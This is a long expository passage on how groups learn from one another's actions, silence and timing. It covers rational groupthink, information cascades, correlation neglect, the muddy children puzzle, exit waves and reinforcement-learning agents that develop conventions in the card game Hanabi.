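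Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014), in *Rational Groupthink*, define the *speed of learning* as the rate at which the chance of error falls. If the chance that a person bets wrongly in period *t* is roughly e^(−rt) when *t* is large, her speed of learning is *r*. For one person with 70% tests,

r = −ln(2√(0.7 × 0.3)) ≈ 0.087

so in the long run her chance of error falls by about 8% per period. If *n* people share their results, each has *n* times as many tests to go on, and the speed is *n* times as high.

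People who see only each other's bets learn far more slowly than people who share their signals. Harel and colleagues prove that the speed of learning from bets alone has an upper limit, however large the group is. For tests that are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 0.34, or 3.9 times the speed of one person alone. For normally distributed signals, it is exactly four times the speed of one person. Four people who share their signals therefore learn at least as fast in the long run as a million who only watch each other act.

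The reason is the possibility of what Harel and colleagues call *rational groupthink*. Suppose the box is blue, but by bad luck everyone bets on red in the first few periods. Each person then needs strong private evidence to break the consensus. Before she switches, her own tests must build up log odds of *q* per period in favour of blue. If the box is blue, her tests favour blue by 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.34 per period on average.

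Someone who is still betting on red after *t* periods must have had tests that favoured blue by less than *qt*. If the box is blue, the chance of this falls over time like e^(−c(q)t), where c(q) gets smaller as *q* approaches 0.34. If the box is red, it is no surprise. Each person who sticks with red therefore adds about c(q) per period to the log odds of red. To outweigh the other *n* − 1 people, a person's own tests must reach

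q = (n − 1) × c(q)

A larger group raises *q* towards 0.34, so people need almost as much evidence as a blue box normally provides before they switch. The chance that all *n* people are still wrong falls at the rate n × c(q), which is slightly more than *q* and never exceeds 0.34. The chance that a given person is wrong can't fall any faster. Solving the equation for 70% tests gives the following limits.

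| Size of group | Speed if they share test results | Speed if they see only bets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times one person's | at most 1.4 times |
| 10 | 10 times | at most 2.3 times |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times | at most 3.7 times |
| Any size | no limit | at most 3.9 times |

If such a wrong consensus lasts, everyone's private evidence eventually points strongly to the right answer. Each person would be almost certain of blue if she considered only her own tests, but she bets on red because nobody else has switched, and the others stay with red for the same reason. In an ordinary cascade, by contrast, many people's signals support the wrong action.

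These limits concern how quickly the remaining doubt disappears, and they don't mean that large groups are usually wrong. If a thousand people with 70% tests all bet in the first period, their bets are independent and the majority is almost certain to be right. Harel and colleagues therefore also consider groups in which each person's signal gets weaker as the group grows, so that the total evidence per period stays the same. In a large enough group of this kind, everyone almost certainly follows the first period's majority for any given number of periods. They are then right at most 84% of the time, whereas if they shared their signals they would be right 98% of the time by the fourth period.

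In that model everyone sees everyone else and cares only about the current period. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2023) drop both assumptions in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*. Their agents see only their neighbours' actions and may deliberately make a poor choice now to learn more from the neighbours' later reactions. If there is a chain of observation from every agent to every other, the speed of learning is at most twice the log odds of the strongest possible signal.

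For tests that are 90% accurate, this means no network can learn more than ten times as fast as one person. A network of 1,000 agents therefore loses at least 99% of its private information. The loss may be greater, because ten is only an upper limit. When everyone sees everyone and considers only the current period, Harel and colleagues' formula gives a lower limit of about 3.4 times the speed of one person.

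The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that agents learned very quickly. Their actions would soon be such strong evidence that no agent's own signals, which build up at a limited rate, could change what she did. Actions would then reveal nothing new, and the public evidence would stop growing, so learning could not have been fast. Learning from others must therefore be slow enough that agents' own signals still influence what they do. Huang and colleagues note that Xavier Vives found a similar effect in markets in 1993. As prices become more informative, traders respond less to their own information, so prices improve more slowly.

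The result is about the long run, but agents can also learn poorly early on. Huang and colleagues calculated what happens in the first ten periods when agents stand in a line and each sees the agent on either side. In every period, however long the line was, the agents were less accurate than five people who shared their signals would have been.

### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the basic cascade model in 1997. They chose at random between an urn with two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and an urn with one "a" and two "b". Participants took turns to draw a ball in private and announce which urn they thought it came from. Each draw therefore indicated the correct urn two-thirds of the time. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

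Despite these results, a larger body of evidence suggests that people are reluctant to copy each other. In 2010 Georg Weizsäcker combined the data from 13 experiments of this kind. This gave him enough decisions to estimate how often each choice was right in a given situation, without assuming that participants reasoned correctly. When people would have done better to follow the others against their own signal, they made the wrong choice more often than not, and so gave up a substantial part of what they could have earned. On average, they went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were higher than 2 to 1, whereas someone who just wanted to be right would do so at anything above even odds.

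This reluctance hurts the individual but helps the people who choose after her, because her choice still reflects her private evidence. It also makes real groups less prone to cascades than the theory predicts.

People seem to make a different mistake, treating copied choices as if they were independent evidence. Economists call this *correlation neglect*. Suppose Carol sees ten red bets in a row. The first two reflect private tests and the other eight are copies, so her probability for red should be 0.845. If she treated all ten as independent, she would put it at about 0.9998. A group that reasoned like this could become almost certain of the wrong colour, and a single public test would no longer change anyone's bet. The danger is greater when agents are copies of one mind, or language models that read each other's answers, as later sections discuss.

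Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann studied correlation neglect in experiments published in 2019. Participants estimated an unknown number from one computer-generated signal and several reports, each of which averaged that signal with a new one. If the first signal was 100 and three reports were each 60, the new signals must each have been 20, so the average of all four signals was 40. Averaging the four numbers on the screen would give 70. Many participants made roughly this mistake, although most could do the arithmetic needed to avoid it. Drawing their attention to the underlying signals improved their estimates considerably.

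Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024), in *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, asked whether people also overlook shared sources when they learn from others' judgements. Participants imagined that they had crashed on one of two planets. Two-thirds of the fish on one planet were blue, and two-thirds on the other were red. Over ten rounds, a participant, A, occasionally caught a fish. A also saw the earlier ratings of two others, B and C, and rated on a seven-point scale which planet they were on. These ratings were announcements, so they revealed more than a bet would.

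The researchers compared each participant's ratings with several models. A naive model treated B's and C's ratings as independent. A more sophisticated one allowed that C might have based its rating partly on B's. Some versions also allowed for people's tendency to repeat their previous rating, and these usually fitted best.

In the first experiment, 146 people played A, while B and C were computer programs whose ratings pointed in opposite directions. All participants saw the same ratings, but the researchers gave groups different information about who could see whose ratings. If C had seen B's ratings and still disagreed, C must have had strong evidence of its own, so red was the best conclusion. Only 34% of the participants who knew that C could see B chose red in the last round. The information still had some effect, because their ratings were closer to red than those of the other groups.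 The naive model best fitted the individual ratings of 48% of all participants and the sophisticated model those of 24%, counting only the versions that allowed for repetition.

The second experiment used groups of three people, A, B and C. A caught a red fish early on, B then caught a blue one, and C caught a red one later. In half of the groups, C could also see B's ratings, and everyone knew this. In those groups, C's rating should have ended up near the middle, because C's red fish cancelled the evidence from B. An observant A could have inferred from C's neutral rating that C had caught a red fish. The naive model was the best fit for 62% of the 21 people in A's position, and the sophisticated model was the best fit for 10%.

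In the third experiment, A did not know who could see whom. When C could see B, each of the two models best fitted 29% of participants, so the evidence for naive reasoning was weaker there. The researchers also ran the sophisticated model in A's position, using the actual ratings. On average it slightly favoured blue, although the group had caught two red fish and one blue, because the model wrongly assumed that B and C had used the same sophisticated reasoning.

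Fränken and colleagues conclude that naive reasoning is surprisingly robust, because the people who played A leaned towards red on average. The lean was only 0.29 points on the scale, with a standard error of 0.25, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that people did better than the model. It does show that correcting for shared sources can backfire when an observer expects the others to make the same corrections.

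## What do timing and silence reveal, and how fast can a belief spread?

In most of the previous section's models, people had to bet when their turn came, so others could learn only from the colour they chose. People who can choose when to act also reveal information by acting early, acting late or doing nothing. If someone hasn't acted, an observer who knows what would have made them act can work out what they haven't seen.

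### The muddy children

Three children, Ann, Bob and Carol, can each see the others' foreheads but not their own. A teacher announces that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. She then repeatedly asks anyone who knows that their own forehead is muddy to stand up. The children respond at the same moment each time, reason perfectly, and have common knowledge of all this.

If only Ann is muddy, she sees two clean foreheads. The mud must be on hers, so she stands up at the first request.

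If Ann and Bob are both muddy, Ann sees mud on Bob and can't yet tell whether she is muddy too. But if she were clean, Bob would see no mud and would stand up at the first request. He stays seated, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way about her, and they both stand up at the second request.

If all three are muddy, Ann sees two muddy foreheads. If she were clean, Bob and Carol would be the only muddy children and would stand up at the second request. They don't, so all three stand up at the third. Only the teacher has spoken, but each round of inaction has ruled out some of the eight possible combinations of muddy and clean foreheads.

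| What the children see or hear | What it rules out | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| The announcement | Nobody is muddy | 7 |
| Nobody stands at the first request | Exactly one child is muddy | 4 |
| Nobody stands at the second request | Exactly two children are muddy | 1 |

When all three children are muddy, the teacher's announcement that someone is muddy adds information, even though each child can already see mud and knows that the others can too. Ann thinks that she may be clean. If she were, Bob would see mud only on Carol and would think that he might be clean too, in which case Carol would see no mud. So Ann doesn't know that Bob knows that Carol knows that someone is muddy. The announcement makes this fact common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

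With two muddy children, the gap is one level lower, because both know that someone is muddy but neither knows that the other knows. With only one, the muddy child first learns from the announcement that someone is muddy.

Without the announcement, the children would stay seated however often the teacher asked. Even a child who saw no mud on the others would have no reason to think that she was muddy, so nobody would stand up first, whichever children were muddy. The fact that they all stay seated therefore doesn't rule out any combination of muddy and clean children.

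The same reasoning works for any number of children, but it takes one request for each muddy child. In Aaronson's version, a hundred muddy children all stand up at the hundredth request. He adds that people can rarely reason reliably past three or four levels of what others know, so a hundred real children would be unlikely to manage it.

### When silence is evidence

Ann can be certain what Bob's inaction means only if he always acts when he should. Suppose they are the two muddy children, and before the first request Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that she is muddy. If she were clean, Bob should stand up, but he is daydreaming and would do so only 80% of the time. When he stays seated, her probability of being muddy rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.83, instead of 1.

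Engineers who design computer networks face the same problem. In *Silence*, Goren and Moses (2018) study computers that share a clock and whose messages always arrive within a fixed time. If one computer always sends a warning when something is wrong, the others can conclude that all is well when no warning arrives, but only because a warning would have arrived otherwise. This saves messages in the usual case, when nothing is wrong, but requires them when something is.

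If the computer might have crashed, its silence shows only that either all is well or it has failed. Goren and Moses solve this by using several computers. Suppose that at most two can crash, and that three would each send a warning if something were wrong. If no warning comes, all must be well, because at least one of the three is still working. In general, when up to *f* computers can crash, it takes silence from *f* + 1 of them to show that all is well. Goren and Moses call such a group a *silent choir*. A follow-up, *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022), notes that the condition in their theorem is necessary but far from sufficient.

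Goren and Moses apply the idea to databases that must jointly accept or abandon a transaction. Among methods that use the fewest possible messages, the fastest earlier one took *n* + 2*f* rounds when nothing went wrong, where *n* is the number of computers and *f* is the maximum number that might crash. For ten computers and up to two crashes, that is 14 rounds, while their method takes three.

### Acting once the evidence is strong enough

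The muddy children have all their private evidence from the start. People choosing a product or looking out for a predator usually gather evidence over time and act when they have enough. *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation on Social Networks* (Karamched, Stolarczyk and colleagues, 2018) models identical agents who do this. Each receives a stream of private observations, independent of everyone else's, about which of two options is right. She adds up the log odds and chooses an option when the total reaches a threshold θ in either direction. Her choice is final, and others can see it but not her evidence.

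Threshold here means a level of confidence, and a threshold of 2.2 corresponds to 90% confidence. A later section covers people who act once a certain number of others have acted.

Before anyone has acted, inaction is informative only if the options require different amounts of confidence. If people need the same confidence to bet on red as on blue, someone who hasn't bet yet is equally likely to lean either way, so an observer learns nothing. If they need less confidence to bet on blue, someone who hasn't bet probably leans towards red, since evidence for blue would soon have made her act. In one of Karamched and colleagues' examples, the thresholds are 2 for one option and −1 for the other. An agent's continued inaction eventually adds 0.5 to the log odds of the option that takes more evidence, which raises the probability an observer gives that option from 0.50 to 0.62. This evidence is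 weak, but an observer of ten such agents, none of whom could see each other, would reach 0.993. Karamched and colleagues suggest that when hardly anyone in a large group buys a desirable new product, their hesitation may indicate a problem with it.

When two agents with unequal thresholds watch each other, they reason somewhat like the muddy children. Each learns from the other's inaction that the other's evidence lies within some range, and adds this to her own evidence. If neither then acts, the range may shrink, and they update again. This continues until one of them acts or neither can learn more without new private evidence. Because neither can change her choice once made, they may end up choosing differently, unlike the agents in an earlier section who took turns stating probabilities.

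### How one decision sets off a wave

Suppose now that everyone needs 90% confidence to bet on either colour. Ann is the first to reach it and bets on red. Her log odds must have been about 2.2, so everyone who sees the bet adds 2.2 to their own.

Bob's evidence had brought him to +0.3, slightly in favour of red. He is now at 2.5 and follows Ann at once. Carol was at −0.5, slightly in favour of blue. She is now at 1.7, a probability of 0.85 for red, and does not follow. Everyone else who leaned even slightly towards red also follows Ann at once, while those who leaned towards blue do not. Their responses to Ann's bet therefore reveal which way each of them was leaning, which nobody could see before.

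These leanings are new evidence. How strong each one is depends on how long people have been gathering evidence. Suppose that by now 60% of them lean towards the true colour. Each follower then adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the log odds of red, and each hold-out subtracts the same amount. What happens next depends on how many followers Carol sees compared with the number of other hold-outs. Karamched and colleagues distinguish five outcomes, which in this example are as follows.

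| Followers minus other hold-outs | What the remaining hold-outs do |
|---|---|
| 6 or more | All bet on red |
| 1 to 5 | Some may bet on red |
| −5 to 0 | Nobody bets, and they go back to gathering evidence |
| −10 to −6 | Some may bet on blue |
| −11 or less | All bet on blue |

If only some of the hold-outs bet, the rest learn more about each other's evidence, and a third or fourth wave may follow. In the last row, people bet on blue after seeing only red bets, because if Ann's bet convinced very few people, most of them must have had evidence for blue.

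Suppose Ann was wrong and the box is blue. In a group of 20, Carol would see about 7 followers and 11 other hold-outs. That is a difference of −4, so nobody else bets and the group stalls. In a group of 200, if 60% still leaned towards blue, she would see about 79 followers and 119 other hold-outs, and all the hold-outs would bet on blue. A larger group is therefore better at correcting an early mistake, although the people who followed Ann cannot change their bets.

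A decision can be worth more than 2.2 to someone who doesn't see everyone. If Dan sees Bob's bet but not Ann's, he has to consider that Bob may have already seen someone else bet. In that case Bob's log odds may have jumped well past the threshold, as they did here. Karamched and colleagues show that in a long line, where each agent sees only the one in front, a decision can be worth more than twice the threshold. The next agent then acts immediately, whatever her own evidence, and so does everyone behind her, as in a herd.

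### How group size changes speed and accuracy

Karamched, Stickler and colleagues (2020), in *Diversity Improves Speed and Accuracy in Social Networks*, work out what happens when everyone in a large group sees everyone else. They measure time so that a person's evidence moves towards the truth by an average of one unit of log odds per unit of time. For *N* people, the average time until the first decision is approximately

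θ² / (4 ln N)

A larger group starts sooner because it is more likely to contain someone whose early evidence happens to point strongly one way. The share of the others who follow at once is about

½ × (1 ± θ/√(4π ln N))

with a plus if the first decision is right and a minus if it is wrong. The followers and hold-outs together then provide evidence for the truth worth about θ²N/(2π ln N) in log odds. With θ = 2.2, the formulas give the following values.

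| Size of group | Time to first decision | Followers if it is right | Followers if it is wrong | Evidence from the first wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 64% | 36% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 62% | 38% | 111 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 58% | 42% | about 56,000 |

Someone deciding alone would take 1.76 units of time on average, so a group of 1,000 typically acts about ten times as fast. Each person has less evidence by then, so each leaning is worth less, but the number of people grows much faster than the value of each leaning falls. Making every hold-out act takes evidence worth 4.4, so in large groups everyone left after the first wave almost certainly chooses correctly in the second.

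Accuracy improves less than speed. The first person to act is wrong 10% of the time, however large the group, and when she is wrong, nearly half of the others follow her. In a very large group, the average person is right about 95% of the time, compared with 90% alone. If people need only 73% confidence to act, the average person is right about 87% of the time in a very large group and 73% alone.

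Most real groups are too small for these formulas, so Bate, Pilgrim and Mann (2026), in *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes*, simulated groups of up to 100, or up to 500 in one analysis. They set θ at 1, which corresponds to 73% confidence, and ran 10,000 simulations for most group sizes. The average decision took 0.47 units of time for someone alone, between 0.11 and 0.14 in groups of ten, and about 0.07 in groups of 100.

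Much of the gain in accuracy also came early. In groups of 15, people were right about 80% of the time, halfway between 73% for a person alone and 87% for a very large group. Groups of more than about 200 did better than 87%, so accuracy must fall again as groups grow further. In very large groups, nearly all the mistakes come from people who follow a wrong first decision. In larger groups, the first decision comes sooner and more people have too little evidence of their own to resist it. The majority's choice still becomes more reliable as groups grow.

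Bate and colleagues also found that the waves often stall. In 45% of groups of three, at least one person was still undecided after learning all they could from the others. When the first decision was wrong, most groups of up to about 30 people still had undecided members, typically slightly more than half the group. This is because a narrow majority of undecided members casts doubt on the first decision but doesn't provide enough evidence for the opposite one.

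The undecided then went back to gathering evidence. The next one to act was less reliable than the first, with an accuracy of 73% in the smallest groups but only about 65% in larger ones. The undecided had all adjusted their beliefs to the same observations, and the next to act was usually the one whose belief was already closest to a threshold. Someone who decides late has therefore not necessarily thought harder.

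These results depend on everyone seeing each wave before anyone gathers more evidence. If some people are slow to react, others may mistake them for holdouts. The evidence must also be independent. If the first people to act share a source or are copies of one mind, their decisions may provide little more evidence than one decision would.

### Why it helps if some people are hasty

A wrong first decision does so much damage in these groups because everyone needs the same level of confidence to decide. The first person's decision is therefore enough to convince anyone who already leans her way. Karamched and colleagues' 2020 paper also covers groups whose members need different levels of confidence.

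If 1,000 hasty people in a group of 15,000 act at 70% confidence (log odds of 0.85) and the other, careful people act at 90%, a hasty person will almost certainly act first. If everyone knows her threshold, they add only 0.85 to their log odds. That convinces the hasty people who lean her way, but so early on, hardly any careful people are close enough to their own threshold to follow. The careful people can then compare how many hasty people followed with how many held out. With 1,000 hasty people, this is usually enough for the careful people to choose correctly at once.

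But people may not know each other's thresholds. Karamched and colleagues also examine *consensus bias*, in which each person assumes that everyone else needs as much confidence as she does. The careful people then take a hasty bet as evidence worth 2.2, and about half of the whole group follows it. The formulas give these approximate results for the three cases, assuming that everyone who isn't misled in the first wave later chooses correctly.

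| | Everyone acts at 90% | 1,000 hasty people, thresholds known | 1,000 hasty people, consensus bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first decision | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Chance that it is wrong | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of group that a wrong first decision misleads | 40% | 3% | 45% |
| Average share who choose wrongly | 4% | 1% | 14% |

A mixed group can therefore be faster and more accurate than a uniform one, even though its first decision is wrong three times as often. If its members have consensus bias, the group is just as fast but much less accurate. This is another case where observers err by assuming they are typical.

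The number of hasty people matters too. If there are too few, the careful people can't learn enough from them to decide. If there are too many, a wrong first decision misleads a large part of the group. The best number also depends on how hasty they are, because others learn almost nothing from people who act on very little evidence. In simulations with several other distributions of thresholds, mixed groups again did better than uniform ones if people knew each other's thresholds.

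### When waiting is a choice

The agents described so far act as soon as they reach their threshold, even if they could learn a lot by waiting a moment. People who understand this may let others go first. Their timing then depends on what they know, so others can learn from it.

Gul and Lundholm (1995), in *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions*, show that people's decisions cluster when they choose both what to do and when to do it. This clustering can look like an information cascade, although nobody is ignoring useful information.

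In one example, Ann and Bob each know one of two numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and both want to forecast the sum. Waiting is worse for someone with a higher number, so whoever has the higher one forecasts first. Ann's number is 60 and Bob's is 20. If they had to forecast at the same time, each would guess 50 for the other's number, so Ann would say 110 and Bob 70.

If they can choose when to speak, Ann waits until someone with a 60 would speak. Bob is still silent, so his number must be below 60, and her best guess for it is 30. She forecasts 90. Bob works out that she has a 60, adds his 20 and forecasts 80, which is correct. Their forecasts are now 10 apart instead of 40, because Ann learned from Bob's silence and Bob from Ann's forecast.

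Gul and Lundholm find that for many kinds of delay cost, the people with the most extreme information act first, as Ann does here. But in a cascade the order is fixed, and the first two people to act may know no more than anyone else.

### Long quiet and sudden exits

People can also keep gathering private evidence while they wait for each other. In *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game*, Murto and Välimäki (2010) study firms that are unsure whether to stay in a new market or leave it permanently. Each firm learns from its own results, which the others can't see, and from whether the others stay or leave.

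In a simple case, several people open workshops in a town that is equally likely to be good or bad for all of them. Each workshop has a 10% chance of winning a large contract in any week if the town is good, and no chance if it is bad. Running a workshop costs money, so an owner who becomes pessimistic enough will close. An owner who has won a contract knows the town is good and stays.

After ten weeks without a contract, an owner's probability that the town is good has fallen from 0.50 to 0.26. Suppose nobody would have closed earlier, so she has learned nothing from the other workshops staying open. Then a neighbour closes. The neighbour can't have won a contract in those ten weeks either, so the owner's probability drops to 0.11. The closure has given her as much evidence as another ten weeks without a contract would have.

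The neighbour's evidence built up slowly, but nobody else could see it until he acted. Beliefs can therefore change abruptly even when nothing about the town has changed and no new evidence has come in. A long quiet period does not necessarily mean that people have learned little.

One closure makes the other owners without contracts want to close too, but they don't all close at once. If they did, any one of them would do better to wait briefly and learn from the number of workshops still open whether the town was good. Murto and Välimäki show that in equilibrium each of these owners closes with some probability. If anyone closes, the rest remain pessimistic and face the same choice again. The *exit wave* ends when a round passes without a closure, which restores some confidence, or when nobody without a contract is left.

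Between waves, the market is quiet. An owner becomes more pessimistic with each week without a contract, but more optimistic when nobody else closes, and the two effects balance. Suppose she has ten neighbours, and after ten weeks those without contracts each have a 1.6% chance of closing in a given week. A week without closures then raises her odds that the town is good just enough to offset her own lack of a contract.

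Murto and Välimäki prove that the timing of the waves and the number of firms that leave in each remain unpredictable even in a market with very many firms. An outsider who knew the true state of the market still couldn't predict when the next wave would come.

Watching each other helps only some firms. In the full model, a firm may have a product that would fail even in a good market. If demand is high, the firms that haven't yet succeeded leave at almost the same time as they would if they knew it was high. If demand is low, they find out too late. Firms with good products benefit because they are less likely to give up too soon, but those with bad products stay too long because others are staying.

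Because the firms steadily receive private evidence, they at least do not wait for each other forever. In an earlier model by Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale (1994), potential investors start with some information about a market but learn nothing more on their own. If they can react to each other quickly enough, they reveal their information in a single burst at the beginning, and investment may then stop for good even though the market is profitable.

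## Can trained agents learn to act so that their partners can read them?

In most of the examples so far, people revealed what they knew while pursuing their own goals. Partners who share a goal have a reason to choose actions that the other will interpret correctly, even if those actions are otherwise slightly worse. Researchers have mostly used the card game Hanabi to test whether computer programs can learn to do this by trial and reward.

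### What a hint carries

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players. Its 50 cards come in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they add, so a perfect score is 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except her own.

On her turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. If she plays a card that doesn't fit on any pile, the team loses one of its three lives. To give a hint, she points out every card of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand, for example "your second and fourth cards are red". The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint and gets one back for each discard.

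*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song et al., 2019) distinguishes two levels of meaning in a hint. If Ann tells Bob that his newest card is red, he learns its colour, as he would even if she had picked the hint at random. But Ann can see his whole hand and has used a scarce token on this card, so Bob may conclude that she wants him to play it. Plays and discards can also carry this second level of meaning, because Ann could have given a hint instead.

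### Beliefs that every player can compute

To interpret Ann's hint, Bob needs to know what she believes, which includes what she believes about his beliefs, and so on. The method that Foerster and colleagues developed, the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), avoids this regress by using the public belief. It repeats four steps:

1. Every player calculates the public belief, which here gives a probability for each possible set of hidden cards and is the same for everyone.
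2. Every player feeds the public belief into the same neural network, which generates a plan for the player whose turn it is. The plan specifies an action for each set of cards that she might be looking at. If the network has to choose at random, the players use random numbers that they agreed on beforehand, so they all get the same plan.
3. The player looks at her teammates' cards and takes the action that the plan specifies for them.
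4. Everyone sees the action, rules out any cards for which the plan specified a different one, and rescales the remaining probabilities.

If *h* is a possible set of hidden cards and *a* is the action, the update is

P(h|a) ∝ P(h) if the plan specifies *a* for *h*, and 0 otherwise.

This is the inversion of a policy described earlier, in the special case where the actor never makes a mistake.

Suppose Bob holds a single card, which is equally likely to be a red 1, a red 2, a blue 1 or a blue 2. No pile has been started, so he can play only a 1. Suppose also that Ann can only hint the card's colour or discard a card of her own. Under the plan, she hints if Bob has a 1 and discards if he has a 2.

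| Bob's card | Before Ann acts | Ann's planned action | After a red hint, literal content only | After a red hint, using the plan | After a discard, using the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 1/4 | Hint red | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Red 2 | 1/4 | Discard | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Blue 1 | 1/4 | Hint blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue 2 | 1/4 | Discard | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

A red hint literally rules out only the blue cards. Under the plan, it also rules out the red 2, because Ann would have discarded if she had seen it, so Bob can safely play his card. If Ann discards, Bob learns that he has a 2, even though she gave him no hint. If the plan were for Ann always to hint the colour, the same hint would leave the red 1 and the red 2 equally likely.

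Two players can start the full game with about 6.2 × 10¹³ different combinations of hands, far too many to list. BAD therefore makes several approximations:

- It stores separate probabilities for each card position, as if the cards were independent, and then adjusts them repeatedly to fit the number of cards of each kind that remain.
- It draws thousands of possible hands from the public belief and checks for which of them the plan specifies the action that the player took.
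- It chooses the planned action for each possible hand separately, because the number of complete plans grows exponentially with the number of hands.
- It mixes in 1% of a simpler belief that ignores what actions imply, which keeps the calculation stable.

BAD averaged 24.17 points in two-player games and got a perfect score in 58.6% of them. The best hand-written program for two players averaged 23.37.

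The agents developed their own conventions. When one agent hinted red or yellow, the other then played its newest card over 80% of the time. They also sometimes tried to play cards that didn't fit, apparently to pass on information. Considering what actions implied reduced uncertainty about the hidden cards by about 40% compared with using only literal hints and card counting. But agents that used a standard neural network without this explicit calculation scored only about a quarter of a point less than BAD.

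### Why exploring makes an agent harder to read

Agents that learn by trial and reward usually take some random actions during training, because otherwise they might never discover better ones. This exploration makes their actions less informative. Suppose Ann ignores the plan 20% of the time and chooses at random between hinting and discarding. She then hints red with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 if Bob has the red 1, and with probability 0.1 if he has the red 2. After a red hint, Bob can be only 90% sure that he has the red 1. If Ann always chose at random, he would be 50% sure, because he would learn only that the card is red.

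Exploration can keep a useful convention from developing. While Ann is exploring, Bob gains less from relying on her hints, so she gains less from giving them, even though both would benefit from the convention once she stopped exploring.

BAD avoids the problem by trying out whole plans at random instead of single actions. Everyone knows which plan Ann is following, so her actions remain fully informative. But the method requires an explicit public belief, which takes a lot of computation and relies on the programmers' knowledge of the game.

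Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a simpler solution. During training, each agent selects two actions per turn. It plays one, which may be random, and shows its teammates the other, which is the action it currently rates best. If Ann hints red at random when she would have preferred to discard, Bob sees both actions and can learn what her preference implies about his card. After training, the agents stop choosing random actions, so the two actions are always the same and teammates no longer need to see the second. The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) also replaces the explicit public belief with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from turn to turn.

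Hu and Foerster used a stricter scoring rule, under which a team that loses all its lives scores zero. The best of their 13 two-player runs averaged 24.01, or 24.08 when the agents also learned to predict hidden facts such as whether their own cards were playable. BAD scores 23.92 under this rule, though Foerster and colleagues trained it under the more lenient one.

Showing teammates the preferred action made little difference with two players, where the best run of the same agent without it averaged 23.96. It helped more in larger teams, and with five players it raised the average over all 13 runs from 21.18 to 22.06.

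### What happens when the partner is a stranger

These agents played with their training partners, and their conventions were often arbitrary. Any two colours could have meant "play your newest card", and agents from another training run might settle on different colours. Researchers test for this with *cross-play*, which pairs agents that trained separately.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 pairs of SAD agents with slightly different networks or random starting points. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own partners and 2.52 with agents from other pairs. In one case, an agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but the other agent followed its own convention and interpreted it as "play your second card".

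Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and win only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Partners who train together learn to choose the same one of the nine and win 1 every time. Strangers cannot agree on one of the nine, so if each picks among them at random, they match one time in nine and win 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is the only one that both can single out, so they do much better by choosing it.

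The researchers' training method, *Other-Play*, leads agents to choose the tenth lever. During training, it randomly relabels any parts of the game that are interchangeable, and does so differently for each partner. The agents look for the policy π that maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where J is the team's average score, π₁ and π₂ are the two partners' parts of the policy, φ is a random relabelling, and E is the average over all relabellings. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so a card that Ann sees as red might look blue to Bob. A convention that gives red a special meaning then fails, but one based on rank can survive.

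| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play improved cross-play while barely lowering the agents' scores with their own partners. The prediction task also helped, probably because it encouraged agents to rely on the literal content of hints. But relabelling the colours doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are labelled. Researchers also have to know in advance which parts of the game are interchangeable.

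In a small test, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an agent that had trained only with its own partner. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent, losing all their lives in 45% of games, and 9.15 points with the second agent, losing all their lives in 85%. The second agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of training. A high score with such similar agents is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will play with people.

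In three-player games, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 points with teammates from their own training run, but 17.36 when each agent came from a different run. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), by several of the same researchers, reports a much smaller drop for a method that builds conventions in levels. At the first level, agents interpret earlier actions as if the players had chosen them at random, so they rely only on the literal content of those actions. At each later level, they interpret actions as if the players had followed the policy from the level below. Separate runs are more likely to arrive at the same conventions because each starts from literal meanings.

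### Unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

Cross-play usually pairs agents trained with the same code, but real strangers may come from different programmers, who could implement the same method differently. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this matters for Other-Play. They varied details such as the network's type and depth and the learning schedule, and tested the agents in Yokai, a newer cooperative game for this kind of research.

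They trained 176 policies with 22 versions of the code and discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own partners. With the remaining versions, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from other runs of the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. The usual test therefore seems reasonable for Other-Play, at least in this game. But a single team chose all the variations, so the versions may differ less than ones written by independent programmers would.

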